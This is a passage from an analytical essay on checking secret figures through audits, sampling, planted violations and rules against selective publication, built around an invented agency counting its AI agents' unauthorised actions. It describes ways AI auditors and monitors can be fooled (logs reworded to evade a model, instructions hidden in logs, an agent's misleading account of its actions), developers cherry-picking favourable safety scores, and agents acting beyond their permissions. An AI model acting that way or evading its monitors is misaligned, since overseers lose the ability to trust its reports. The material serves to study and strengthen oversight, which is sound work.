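A rate of 1% would mean 4,000 false entries, but the agency would have to change only 14 labels to make the worst programme look spotless. A random check of 300 entries would have about a 1% chance of finding one of them, and a 95% chance would require checking about 77,000. Network recordings held by someone else would be more useful for detecting fraud this small, because software can compare them with all 400,000 entries.

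## Having cleared auditors check the records

A proof can confirm that 36 of the agency's records carry the label for an unauthorised action. To check whether 36 is correct, someone has to read the records and look for activity missing from them. A cleared auditor can do both, but readers then have to trust the auditor.

### What an auditor can check

Accountants find false entries by checking entries against outside evidence, and missing entries by starting from the outside evidence and looking for the matching entry. An auditor at the invented agency could check for false entries by comparing 200 logged runs with the logs of the computers the agent used. Reading even all 400,000 logged runs would not reveal a programme that logged nothing, so to look for missing runs, the auditor could go through the agency's bills for computing time and check that every programme billed also reported its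 runs.

Auditors can also test the labels. Suppose the agency's reviewers looked at 90 suspicious runs and confirmed 36 as unauthorised. An auditor could label the same 90 without knowing the reviewers' answers. If the auditor agreed on those 36 but also judged 9 of the other 54 to be unauthorised, the count would rise to 45, and the auditor could ask whether all 9 came from one programme that interprets its permissions generously.

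A proof that a figure was calculated correctly can't reveal faults in the evidence behind it. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and, more importantly, that the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of its own tests of the model.

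### The terms of an audit

What an auditor's approval is worth depends on four terms, which the publisher and auditor should settle before the work begins.

An auditor whom the publisher picks, pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient. Using a public body as auditor avoids this conflict of interest when the publisher is a company, but a government agency and its official auditor may both answer to the same president or minister.

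Some auditors read only the finished report. Others can see the records behind it, choose which records to see, or interview staff without a manager in the room. When the published figure is a count, it matters most that auditors choose the records themselves, because a sample of 300 runs picked by the agency is almost no evidence that the count is right.

Someone has to remove secrets from the auditor's public report, and if the publisher does this, it can also remove criticism. If the publisher must have final approval over what is removed, the auditor should at least be free to disclose that something was removed and whether the conclusions depend on it.

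If the auditor can publish only with permission, readers can't tell whether silence means that the audit went badly or that it never took place. The agency could instead agree in advance that the auditor will always publish one of three verdicts: "confirmed", "not confirmed" or "unable to check". These verdicts would reveal very little about the records.

### The 54 terrorism cases

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls. Officials defended its surveillance by saying it had contributed to 54 terrorism cases. The details were classified, and the figure combined cases involving the phone records with cases involving Section 702 surveillance.

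A small federal agency, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, had the clearances to examine the list. Only 12 of the 54 cases involved the phone records. In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case in which those records made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation into a threat to the United States. In seven years the records had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect. He had not been planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway.

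The 54 cases were real, but the figure was misleading because it counted every case to which either programme had contributed something. The public wanted to know whether collecting everyone's phone records had stopped any attacks, and answering that took someone with access to the 12 files. Congress ended the bulk collection the following year.

The board's later work makes this finding more believable. In July 2014 it reported that the Section 702 programme had first alerted the government to unknown terrorists or plots in about 30 cases, which a board that was simply hostile to surveillance would be unlikely to report. Two of the board's five members also published dissents from the majority's view that the phone records programme was illegal, so readers could see where members who had read the same secret files disagreed.

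### The board since 2025

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members. That left one member, the Republican Beth Williams, and the board needs three for a quorum. Two of the dismissed members sued. A federal judge ruled in May that their removal was unlawful, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board approved the project in December 2024, when it still had a quorum. The staff continued the work, and the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) came out in April, shortly before Congress had to decide whether to renew the law. No board with a quorum ever voted on the finished report, which lists Williams as the only member.

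The staff concluded that the country is safer with Section 702. They reported that 98.5% of the FBI's searches for Americans followed the rules between April and November 2024, and that the NSA had followed its rules for choosing foreign targets at least 99.82% of the time since 2021. Every recorded FBI search for an American now gets one review beforehand and two afterwards. None of these reviews would catch a search that the system failed to record, as happened with the FBI's old filter.

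The report also contains unflattering figures. The FBI's searches for politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. But the public summary is much vaguer about the value of searching for Americans than the board was in 2014. Officials told the staff about "a number of threats" that such searches helped avert, but the summary doesn't give the number. The White House, the agencies and Congress received a longer classified version.

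The staff may well be right, but their report deserves less weight than the board's earlier ones. A one-member board cannot publish a dissent, and everyone working on the report knew that the president had just removed three of the board members they worked for.

### Britain's commissioner

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge with a staff of inspectors, oversees surveillance by the police and intelligence agencies. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires public authorities to report their own errors to the commissioner. The commissioner's annual report must include the number of errors, how many were serious, and how many victims the commissioner informed. The prime minister may cut secret material before publication but must tell Parliament whether anything has been removed, a requirement missing from California's law. In most circumstances, only a vote of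 both Houses of Parliament can remove the commissioner.

The figures include the total needed to calculate an error rate. For 2015, a predecessor of the office counted roughly 1,200 errors in obtaining phone and internet records and about 760,000 items obtained, or about 16 errors per 10,000 items. A rise in this rate could mean that authorities made more mistakes or that they reported them more honestly.

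The system failed badly over MI5, the domestic intelligence agency. In January 2023 a tribunal ruled that from late 2014 until 2019 MI5 had unlawfully held some of the data it gathered under warrants. People inside MI5 had known about the problem for years, but the agency didn't explain it to the commissioner until early 2019. Inspectors visited throughout that period and had the legal right to see whatever they asked for, but they didn't know what to ask for. An auditor of the invented agency could fail in the same way if they relied on its managers to explain where the records were.

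### METR inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research is one of the most detailed outside checks on an AI company so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. As Brinsa points out, it neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

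METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence, an index that combines many test scores, gave an estimate of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Reasonable changes to the analysis moved the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

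Readers can examine that index, but METR relied more on evidence that Anthropic redacted, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the public case is weaker than the private one, but they cannot judge how much weaker.

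Redactions don't always matter this much. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what was missing, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and confirmed that none of it had affected the conclusions. A short list like this takes the publisher almost no effort and helps readers judge how much the redactions matter.

METR criticised Anthropic even though Anthropic controlled the evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But the reviewers thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. They could reach this view because Anthropic had shown them the private version of its August report, which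 was less confident than the public one.

Anthropic also controlled the scope of the work. Partway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so nothing suggests that Anthropic was suppressing a bad result. But a publisher that feared a bad result could drop a check in the same way, so it is useful that METR disclosed the change.

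The British Parliament then tried to see the missing evidence. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, Pip White (2026), wrote to Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, on 4 December, declining to provide the unredacted report because the material was commercially sensitive. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is hard to answer, because Anthropic's stated worry is that rival developers would benefit, and a parliamentary committee is not one. The main risk would be a leak from the committee, which Anthropic could reduce by letting a few members read the report in a secure room.

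### Checks that only a government can make

Some judgments require knowledge that the publisher isn't allowed to have. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear arsenal, knows which technical questions would help someone build a bomb, but much of that knowledge is classified. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier, developed with the NNSA, that separates dangerous conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that its staff were allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, tested it on several hundred artificial prompts, and had the NNSA compare the results with its own labels.

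The reported accuracy was about 96%. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. For these figures to be consistent, roughly three-quarters of the test prompts must have been dangerous, whereas in real use hardly any conversations are. If one conversation in a million were dangerous, software that never flagged anything would be 99.9999% accurate. If the test included 100 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%, even though the test found none, and that would mean 30,000 false alarms per million conversations. Anthropic did see false alarms when the classifier ran on real conversations, including some conversations about nuclear news from the Middle East.

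The division of labour is still a good model for the invented agency. The NNSA never had to explain its classified reasoning, and the test didn't require Anthropic to hand over users' conversations. But the NNSA helped design the classifier, so an outside auditor should run any later test, preferably on a sample of real conversations.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave a different kind of assurance in December 2026, when it publicly confirmed a warning from the NSA. The NSA had just said that AI companies had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, but it had not identified the algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms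 either. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two days later OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their unreleased models had found the weaknesses and that the companies would not publish their methods.

The British confirmation makes it very unlikely that the American warning was a mistake or a bluff. But the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so the two governments were not independent sources. A second opinion is worth most when the second expert has repeated the work. Whitehouse's statement also didn't settle how serious the problem was. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that the NSA's own notice called the discoveries a significant threat, while a joint statement from the NSA and two other federal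 bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Readers who can't see the evidence can't tell which description is more accurate.

A mathematical attack is unusual because its discoverers could sometimes prove that it works without explaining it. They could break a code and let the public check the result, though this would reveal which algorithm was weak. The agency can't prove a count of what happened in 12 secret programmes this way, so it has to let someone inspect the records.

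### How many records to check

Suppose an auditor reads 300 randomly chosen runs that the invented agency labelled clean and finds no violations. As with the random checks for false entries, this gives about 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the runs labelled clean contain violations. But 1% of 400,000 runs is 4,000, more than a hundred times the published count of 36.

If n random checks find no missed events, the 95% upper limit on their true rate is about 3 divided by n. To show that the true total is at most double the published one, the auditor must rule out more than 36 missed events, which requires a limit of 36 in 400,000. That takes about 33,000 checks, all of them clean. At ten minutes each, they would take 5,500 hours, or about three people working for a year.

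An honest agency that had missed only four events could still fail this test, because the 33,000 checks would have about a 29% chance of finding at least one of them. If the auditor finds one, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and supporting the same claim would take about 53,000 checks. If reviewers recognise only half the violations they read, the number of checks needed doubles in both cases.

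**Risk-based sampling** makes better use of the auditor's time. Suppose 20,000 of the runs involved sensitive systems or unusual agent behaviour. If the auditor checks 3,000 of these and finds nothing, there are probably no more than 20 missed events in the group. If the same number of checks were spread over all the runs and found nothing, there could still be as many as 400 missed events overall.

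This doesn't cover the other 380,000 runs, so the auditor should sample those too and weight the results. Suppose the auditor checks 3,000 runs in each group and finds three violations among the risky runs and one among the rest. Each violation found in the risky group represents about 7 runs (20,000 ÷ 3,000), while the one in the ordinary group represents about 127. The estimate is therefore 20 + 127 = 147 missed events, although the auditor found only 4. Most of that estimate comes from a single violation, and the ordinary group could plausibly contain anything from 3 to about 700. The auditor should therefore check more ordinary runs before publishing.

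The auditor also has to decide which runs count as risky. If the agency lists the risky runs itself, a programme manager can hide a violation by leaving that run off the list.

### Planted cases

An auditor can estimate how many violations the agency's reviewers miss by planting some, which takes far less work than reading 33,000 clean runs. If the auditor secretly adds 50 made-up violations to the logs and the reviewers catch 45, their detection rate is about 90%, so the 36 real violations they found suggest a true total of about 40. With only 50 planted cases, the detection rate could plausibly be from 78% to 97%, which puts the total between 37 and 46.

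If the planted violations are more obvious than real ones, the test will overstate how well the reviewers catch real violations. Reviewers who suspect a test may also read more carefully than usual. The auditor could base the planted violations on past ones that the agency nearly missed. The auditor should also file a sealed list of the fake cases beforehand, so that nobody can later dispute which ones were fake, and remove them all from the records before the agency computes its figure.

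Adding false entries to a log tests the reviewers but not the logging system. To test the logging system, the auditor must have an agent do something forbidden but harmless, such as opening a decoy file, and then check whether the action appears in the log. Such a test might have exposed the FBI's filter years earlier.

AI developers have started to allow similar tests. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents, and found several. OpenAI has since said that it fixed those that affected the live system, though METR has not verified this. Any count of incidents that relied on the earlier monitor would need a warning about these weaknesses.

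### Dependence, clearances and redaction

Auditors of AI companies are often close to the people they audit. One member of the METR team at Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". Gyges cites METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

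The last objection is the strongest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially. But an evaluator that takes no money from a company can still depend on it for access. METR has acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A company can also turn an evaluator away. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

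Still, Gyges goes too far in treating METR as no check at all. Less than two months later, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models had crossed a safety threshold. METR's work is better suited to catching an honest company's mistakes than to catching fraud. METR admitted that the methods it used in its 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report would not have withstood a developer trying to game them.

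A legal right of access would help most, because auditors who can't be shut out have less to fear from publishing criticism. Illinois will require large developers to have independent audits from 2028, but the developers will still hire the auditors. A regulator could instead choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on all developers. It could also rotate auditors every few years and bar them from working for a company for a year or two after auditing it. These rules would shrink the already small pool of eligible auditors who understand the most advanced models, so regulators may have to allow some past ties to developers and require auditors to disclose them.

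Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a more basic objection. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing independently, argues that it is too early to talk of auditing because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Accountants can sign off a company's books because accounting has standards. Without such standards, an auditor's verdict is one expert's opinion, and other experts need to see the evidence to challenge it. This is a good argument against relying on secret audits for broad judgments such as "the risk is low". It is weaker against the invented agency's figure, because two auditors using the same written definition should usually agree on whether an agent opened a forbidden file.

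Auditors with the right clearances are scarce, because getting a clearance can take months and the most secret programmes each require separate permission. An auditor admitted to only 11 of 12 programmes can't confirm a total for all 12. The agency could start the paperwork before the reporting year begins and borrow cleared inspectors from other departments to examine individual programmes.

Each auditor is another target for spies and thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Auditors can lower this risk by working only on the publisher's computers, but the publisher could then watch which records they open and guess what they suspect. Auditors can avoid both problems by using their own machine and keeping it in the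 publisher's building.

**Redaction.** An auditor should compare the full report with the public version. Anthropic allowed this for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by sharing drafts with and without the redactions. The February 2026 report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. For the invented agency, a judge or a legislative committee could settle disputes over cuts, and the agency could set a date for releasing material whose value fades.

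Legislators can also demand to see the full records. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted Anthropic's redactions as necessary for getting METR's report at all, but urged Congress to subpoena the full version. A committee with its own technical staff could then tell the public whether it agreed with METR, without publishing the evidence.

### AI systems as auditors

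An AI system could read every record and release only a verdict. It needs no salary, it could read 400,000 logs in days, and the agency could erase its working memory afterwards. This would ease the shortage of cleared people, and the audit would not have to rely on a small sample.

The agency and its critics would first agree on a model, its instructions and the permitted answers. The model would run on a computer with no outside connection, ideally in a secure enclave. It would read the logs and release one of the agreed answers, such as "the true count is between 33 and 39". The answers must be fixed in advance because a model that could write freely might reveal secrets in its explanation, by accident or because someone had tampered with it. The number of questions must also be small, because the answers to several hundred could together identify the runs that contained violations.

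When violations are rare, the model's verdicts are unreliable unless people check them. Suppose 400,000 runs contain 40 unauthorised actions, and the model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one clean run in a thousand. It will flag 36 real violations and about 400 clean runs. A published count of 436 would be more than ten times the true number. But the model is still very useful as a filter, because cleared reviewers would have to read 436 runs instead of 400,000. Once they had confirmed the 36, they could sign those labels for use in a proof of the total.

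An AI auditor can also be manipulated in ways that a person cannot. A dishonest agency with a copy of the model could privately reword its logs until the model no longer flagged the violations. It could also hide an instruction to the auditor in a log. An agent's own account of its actions can mislead the auditor without anyone intending it, as when Anthropic's monitoring software accepted a model's claim that the organisation it was attacking was simulated. If the same company made both the agent and the auditor, the two may share blind spots.

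Some of these weaknesses have practical remedies. The critics could choose the model only after the agency has committed to its records, which would make it much harder for the agency to rehearse against that model. Models from two or three companies could read the same logs, and people could examine every disagreement. The auditor could also plant violations to measure how many each model misses, and put some of them in logs that contain misleading explanations.

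The agency would still decide which logs to load onto the sealed computer. If it loaded the records of 11 programmes and left out a twelfth, a model reading those records would have no way to detect the omission. To find the missing programme, someone has to go through the bills, walk around the buildings and ask the staff what else is running, and for now that person needs a clearance.

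## Preventing selective publication

A publisher can mislead people with figures that are true, proved and audited by choosing which ones to release. Suppose the invented agency's 36 unauthorised actions happen at random through the year, an average of 9 per quarter, and each quarter has 100,000 runs. Some quarters will have 12 and others 6. If the agency publishes only its best quarter each year, the public will see an average rate of about 6 per 100,000 runs instead of 9.

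Shorter periods give the agency more figures to choose from. Its best month of the year would have 0.6 events on average, or about 1.8 per 100,000 runs, and nearly half of all years would include a month with no events.

The agency could also create a false downward trend. If it published a quarter's count only when it was lower than any previous count, the latest published figure would fall from about 9 at the start to about 6 after a year and 4.5 after three years, even if the agents never improved. A zero-knowledge proof of each published total would still be valid, and an auditor who checked only the published quarters would find nothing wrong.

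### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that hiding bad results shouldn't work, because people will assume the worst about anyone who stays silent. Suppose everyone knows that the agency has a count for the quarter, that it can't publish a false one, and that every count from 0 to 18 is equally likely.

If readers assumed that an agency that published nothing had the average count of 9, agencies with 8 or fewer would gain by publishing. Readers would then conclude that a silent agency had between 9 and 18, or 13.5 on average. Agencies with 13 or fewer would then publish too, leaving only counts of 14 to 18 unpublished. Readers would raise their guess to 16, and agencies with 15 or fewer would publish. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only an agency with 18 has nothing to gain by publishing.

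Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a publisher can hide its worst figures if outsiders can't tell whether it has anything to disclose. Suppose there is an even chance that the agency has no count it can release. Readers who see no figure allow for that chance and estimate about 10.6 events, so the agency publishes only if its count is 10 or lower. Even if the chance is only one in ten, the agency can hide any count of 14 or more.

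Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell why an agency hasn't published a figure. They may not know that the agency runs AI agents, or whether anyone has counted what the agents did wrong. A classification officer may have blocked the figure, but the agency often can't prove this without revealing the secret. This doubt also hurts honest agencies, since readers will treat an agency that had 5 events but couldn't publish the number as if it had 10.6.

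Readers are probably more trusting than the theory assumes. In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people who received no number guessed too favourably about the player who had withheld it. Unravelling also depends on readers being able to punish non-disclosure, and citizens can't switch to another intelligence agency the way shoppers can avoid a seller who won't discuss a product's faults.

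### Deaths from American strikes

In July 2016 the Obama administration published its first count of deaths from counterterrorism strikes outside war zones. ODNI's *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) reported 473 strikes from January 2009 to the end of 2015, which killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. Non-governmental organisations' estimates of non-combatant deaths for the same period ranged from more than 200 to slightly more than 900, all well above the government's range.

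ODNI said the gap arose because the government had secret intelligence about who belonged to an armed group, and because some local news reports repeated terrorist propaganda. It also said that its count of non-combatants included people whom analysts lacked sufficient basis to call combatants. All of this may be true, but outsiders couldn't test it because ODNI published one total for seven years, with no breakdown by year, country or strike.

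The next release was easier to compare because it covered a single year. ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) listed 53 strikes and one non-combatant death. Purkiss (2017), of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, reported the bureau's count of 49 strikes and four to six civilian deaths. The two sides nearly agreed on the number of strikes, so most of their disagreement was probably about which of the dead were civilians.

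The Trump administration published no further summaries. It ignored the May 2018 deadline, according to Bloomberg News (2019), and revoked the requirement in March 2019. It could already have reduced the reported count without breaking any rule, because the summary left out strikes in areas of active hostilities, and in 2017 the administration had designated parts of Yemen and Somalia as such areas.

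The order that ended the summaries, *Revocation of Reporting Requirement* (Federal Register, 2019), noted that a separate law already required the Pentagon to report civilian casualties every year. But that law covers only military operations, so CIA strikes dropped out of public reporting. Just Security urged Congress to require intelligence agencies to report civilian casualties too.

The Pentagon's report has survived because a law requires it, and a president can't repeal a law alone. The report has included very bad news. The edition for 2025 lists 153 civilians killed and 243 injured, according to the *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* from Senator Reed's office. The Pentagon had counted two deaths for 2024 (Al-Monitor, 2026). All 153 died in three strikes in Yemen, so the report counts no civilians among the people killed in 2025 in American attacks on boats suspected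 of carrying drugs.

The law has been less successful at getting the report out on time. It is due each 1 May, but the 2025 edition reached Congress in August 2026, and The Nation (2024) reported that the 2022 edition was almost a year late. The cost of preparing the document doesn't explain the delays. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* estimates that it cost about $2,450 to prepare, though investigating the strikes must have cost far more.

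### Measures of the Afghan war

The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), an independent American watchdog, obtained figures on the war from the military and published them quarterly. One of the most closely watched was the share of Afghanistan's districts that the government controlled or influenced. It fell from 72% in November 2015 to 53.8% in October 2018, the lowest SIGAR had recorded.

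In April 2019 SIGAR reported that the military had stopped assessing district control. The NATO command in Kabul said the assessments were of little use to its commander in making decisions. That explanation may have been sincere, since the assessments were partly subjective. But in November 2017 the previous commander, General John Nicholson, had set a public goal of bringing 80% of the population under government control within two years. Eleven months later the share was 63.5%. The command probably wouldn't have dropped the measure if the share had been close to 80%.

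Other figures became secret. In 2017 the military classified the number of Afghan soldiers and police killed, at the Afghan government's request. In 2020 the NATO command restricted the number of enemy attacks because officials were using it in negotiations with the Taliban. John Sopko, the inspector general, complained that the Taliban and ordinary Afghans knew who held each district, and only the American taxpayers funding the war did not. His argument is strong for district control but weaker for casualties, because the Taliban could not have counted those precisely.

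SIGAR was free to criticise the military and did so often, but it couldn't publish a measure that the military no longer calculated.

### An overdue court opinion

On 17 March 2026 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved another year of surveillance under Section 702, in an opinion that is still secret. According to The American Prospect, which cites the New York Times, the court objected to the filter tools that analysts use on the collected messages and ordered the agencies to rebuild them so that they follow the rules for searches about Americans. Searches made with such tools may be missing from the official counts. Congress was debating whether to renew the law when the government had published the favourable counts but not the court's criticism of the tools.

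Members of Congress could read the opinion, but the public and most outside experts could not. On 30 April Senator Ron Wyden obtained a letter from the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asking the administration to release the opinion within 15 days, according to his office's *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*. The administration missed that deadline. In June, nine days before the law lapsed, Wyden (2026) told fellow senators that the opinion described "serious abuses" and left a classified letter with the details for them to read in a secure office.

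Some reporters thought Wyden's other warnings about secret law were about the opinion. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) reports from unnamed sources that he was warning about a different classified opinion. People outside the government can easily make this kind of mistake when they know only that something bad is being kept from them.

Federal law gave the administration 180 days to declassify the March opinion. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the deadline passed on 13 September. In October, Wyden and Senator Adam Schiff demanded, by 6 November, an explanation and the names of the officials responsible, according to *Senators* (2026), an online article relaying WIRED's reporting. On 24 November, when the opinion was 72 days overdue, the privacy group EPIC sued for it.

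It was still unpublished on 4 December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. The administration had asked Congress to restore the law, and surveillance can continue until 17 March 2027 in any case. Supporters wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, points out that this would settle the matter before a new Democratic majority, which is more likely to demand reforms, takes over.

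The administration may have a good reason to withhold parts of the opinion, since details of the filters could help surveillance targets. But the government has already published a redacted 2025 opinion describing an earlier FBI filter, so it evidently can discuss these tools in public.

A deadline for starting to release records can also achieve little. The Cato Institute, a think tank, is suing for FBI records about violations of the Section 702 rules. Eddington (2026), in *FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records*, reports that up to 39,650 pages were at issue, including some possible duplicates, and that the FBI planned a first monthly release of 128 pages. At that pace, releasing all 39,650 would take almost 26 years.

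### Picking the best of many AI models

AI developers can choose which results to publish before anyone else knows that there was a choice. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to give each model a score, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64% of the time.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let a few favoured companies privately test many versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted models to the real site and found that a company could gain an advantage even by entering identical copies, because scores vary by chance.

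A 100-point gain may be only partly luck. The best of ten random draws averages about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain that large implies a standard deviation of roughly 65 points. Real differences between versions would normally account for some of that spread. Choosing the best version is ordinary product development, and fresh votes after release would gradually remove the part of the score that was luck. But a reader who sees only one score can't tell how much of the gain was luck.

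The company also has to release the version it tested. In April 2025, Meta advertised the Arena score of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that ranked second. The version the public could download ranked 32nd.

A safety figure could mislead in the same way. If a developer ran its safety test on 10 slightly different versions of a model, or on one version with 10 different sets of instructions, it could publish the lowest rate of misbehaviour without falsifying anything. A proof that the committed model got the published score would not reveal the other nine attempts.

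### Rules that limit the choice

A publication calendar set by law is the best place to start because it removes most of the doubt about whether the agency has a figure, which Dye's argument depends on. If the agency must publish a count on 1 March every year, everyone knows that it should have one. An agency that can't publish should have to issue a statement on that date, such as "We have calculated the figure for 2026 and are withholding it for security reasons. The inspector general has seen it."

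The figure has to be published in time for the decisions it will inform. Even if the administration had met the 180-day deadline for the court opinion, it could have published the opinion three months after the law lapsed. The invented agency's figure should come out early enough for members of the legislature to ask questions before they vote on the agency's budget.

**Registering measures in advance** stops a publisher from choosing a definition after seeing the results. The best evidence comes from medicine, where Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied large heart disease trials funded by the US government. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found that the treatment had a significant benefit on the main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome beforehand, only 2 of 25 did. Registration probably explains much of the drop, though other changes in medicine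 may have contributed.

Registration does little if nobody compares the plan with the results. A team led by Ben Goldacre checked 67 trials in leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported exactly the outcomes they had registered. The agency should name someone to make this comparison. It should also register only a few main measures and publish all of them, since an agency that registered 50 could still highlight the most favorable one in its press release. If the definitions are classified, the agency can deposit them with a legislative committee or publish a cryptographic commitment to them.

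**A commitment for every period** would show readers how many figures the agency had withheld. At the end of each quarter, the agency would publish a commitment, which is a short fingerprint of the count, whether or not it planned to release the count itself. If it later released only one of four counts, and that count was 6, readers would know that 6 might be the lowest of the four and could allow for that. Chatbot Arena could similarly publish how many versions each company had tested.

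The agency could cheat by committing to a meaningless number, so it would also need to prove that each commitment contains a total computed from its records. It should publish one commitment per quarter for the whole agency, even in a quarter when no agents ran, to avoid revealing when a programme began. These measures would not force the agency to open a commitment, but it could no longer pretend that it had never done the count.

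Zeros and revisions need their own rules. If the agency publishes nothing for a quarter with no unauthorised actions, outsiders can't tell whether there were none or the agency hid a bad result. The agency should therefore publish the zero. If a zero would itself reveal a secret, the agency could publish a range every quarter instead.

First counts often turn out to be too low. When the Pentagon counted 153 civilian deaths for 2025, it was still assessing reports of harm from 15 other incidents in Yemen. An official told The Intercept (2026) that the backlog was a bad sign for how strikes in the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, would be assessed. A publisher can exploit such delays by announcing a low first count and quietly correcting it a year later. Each new report should show the old and revised figures together and state how many cases are unresolved.

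**Release by another body** stops the agency from holding back a completed figure. An inspector general, for example, could receive the counts automatically and publish them on the due date. But SIGAR's experience shows that the body also needs either the power to make the agency keep collecting the data or enough access to the raw records to do the counting itself. Chatbot Arena was independent of the companies it ranked but still let them choose which scores to publish, so an outside publisher also needs a rule requiring it to publish the results of every completed test.

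**Automatic declassification** can deal with figures that are too sensitive to publish now. A deadline isn't automatic if an official must act before anything is published, as the court opinion shows. The law on the Pentagon's casualty report has a better default, requiring publication unless the defence secretary certifies that it would threaten national security. The invented agency could give its figure to the inspector general with orders to publish it after two years unless the agency's head signs a similar certificate, so inaction would allow publication.

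An agency's head could sign a certificate every time, so each certificate should expire after a year and go to an independent reviewer cleared to see the figure. Declassifying one number is far quicker than reviewing thousands of pages if the agency has already checked what the number would reveal.

**Penalties** are missing from most of these schemes. The administration missed the deadline for the court opinion, and by early December the main consequences were angry letters and a lawsuit. Fining a government agency mostly moves public money from one account to another. Congress could instead hold back part of an agency's budget until it publishes the figure, or end a surveillance certification early if the court opinion that approved it is still secret after 180 days. Ending a certification would put real pressure on the government, but it could shut down a valuable programme over a paperwork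 delay, so a court should be able to grant a short extension.

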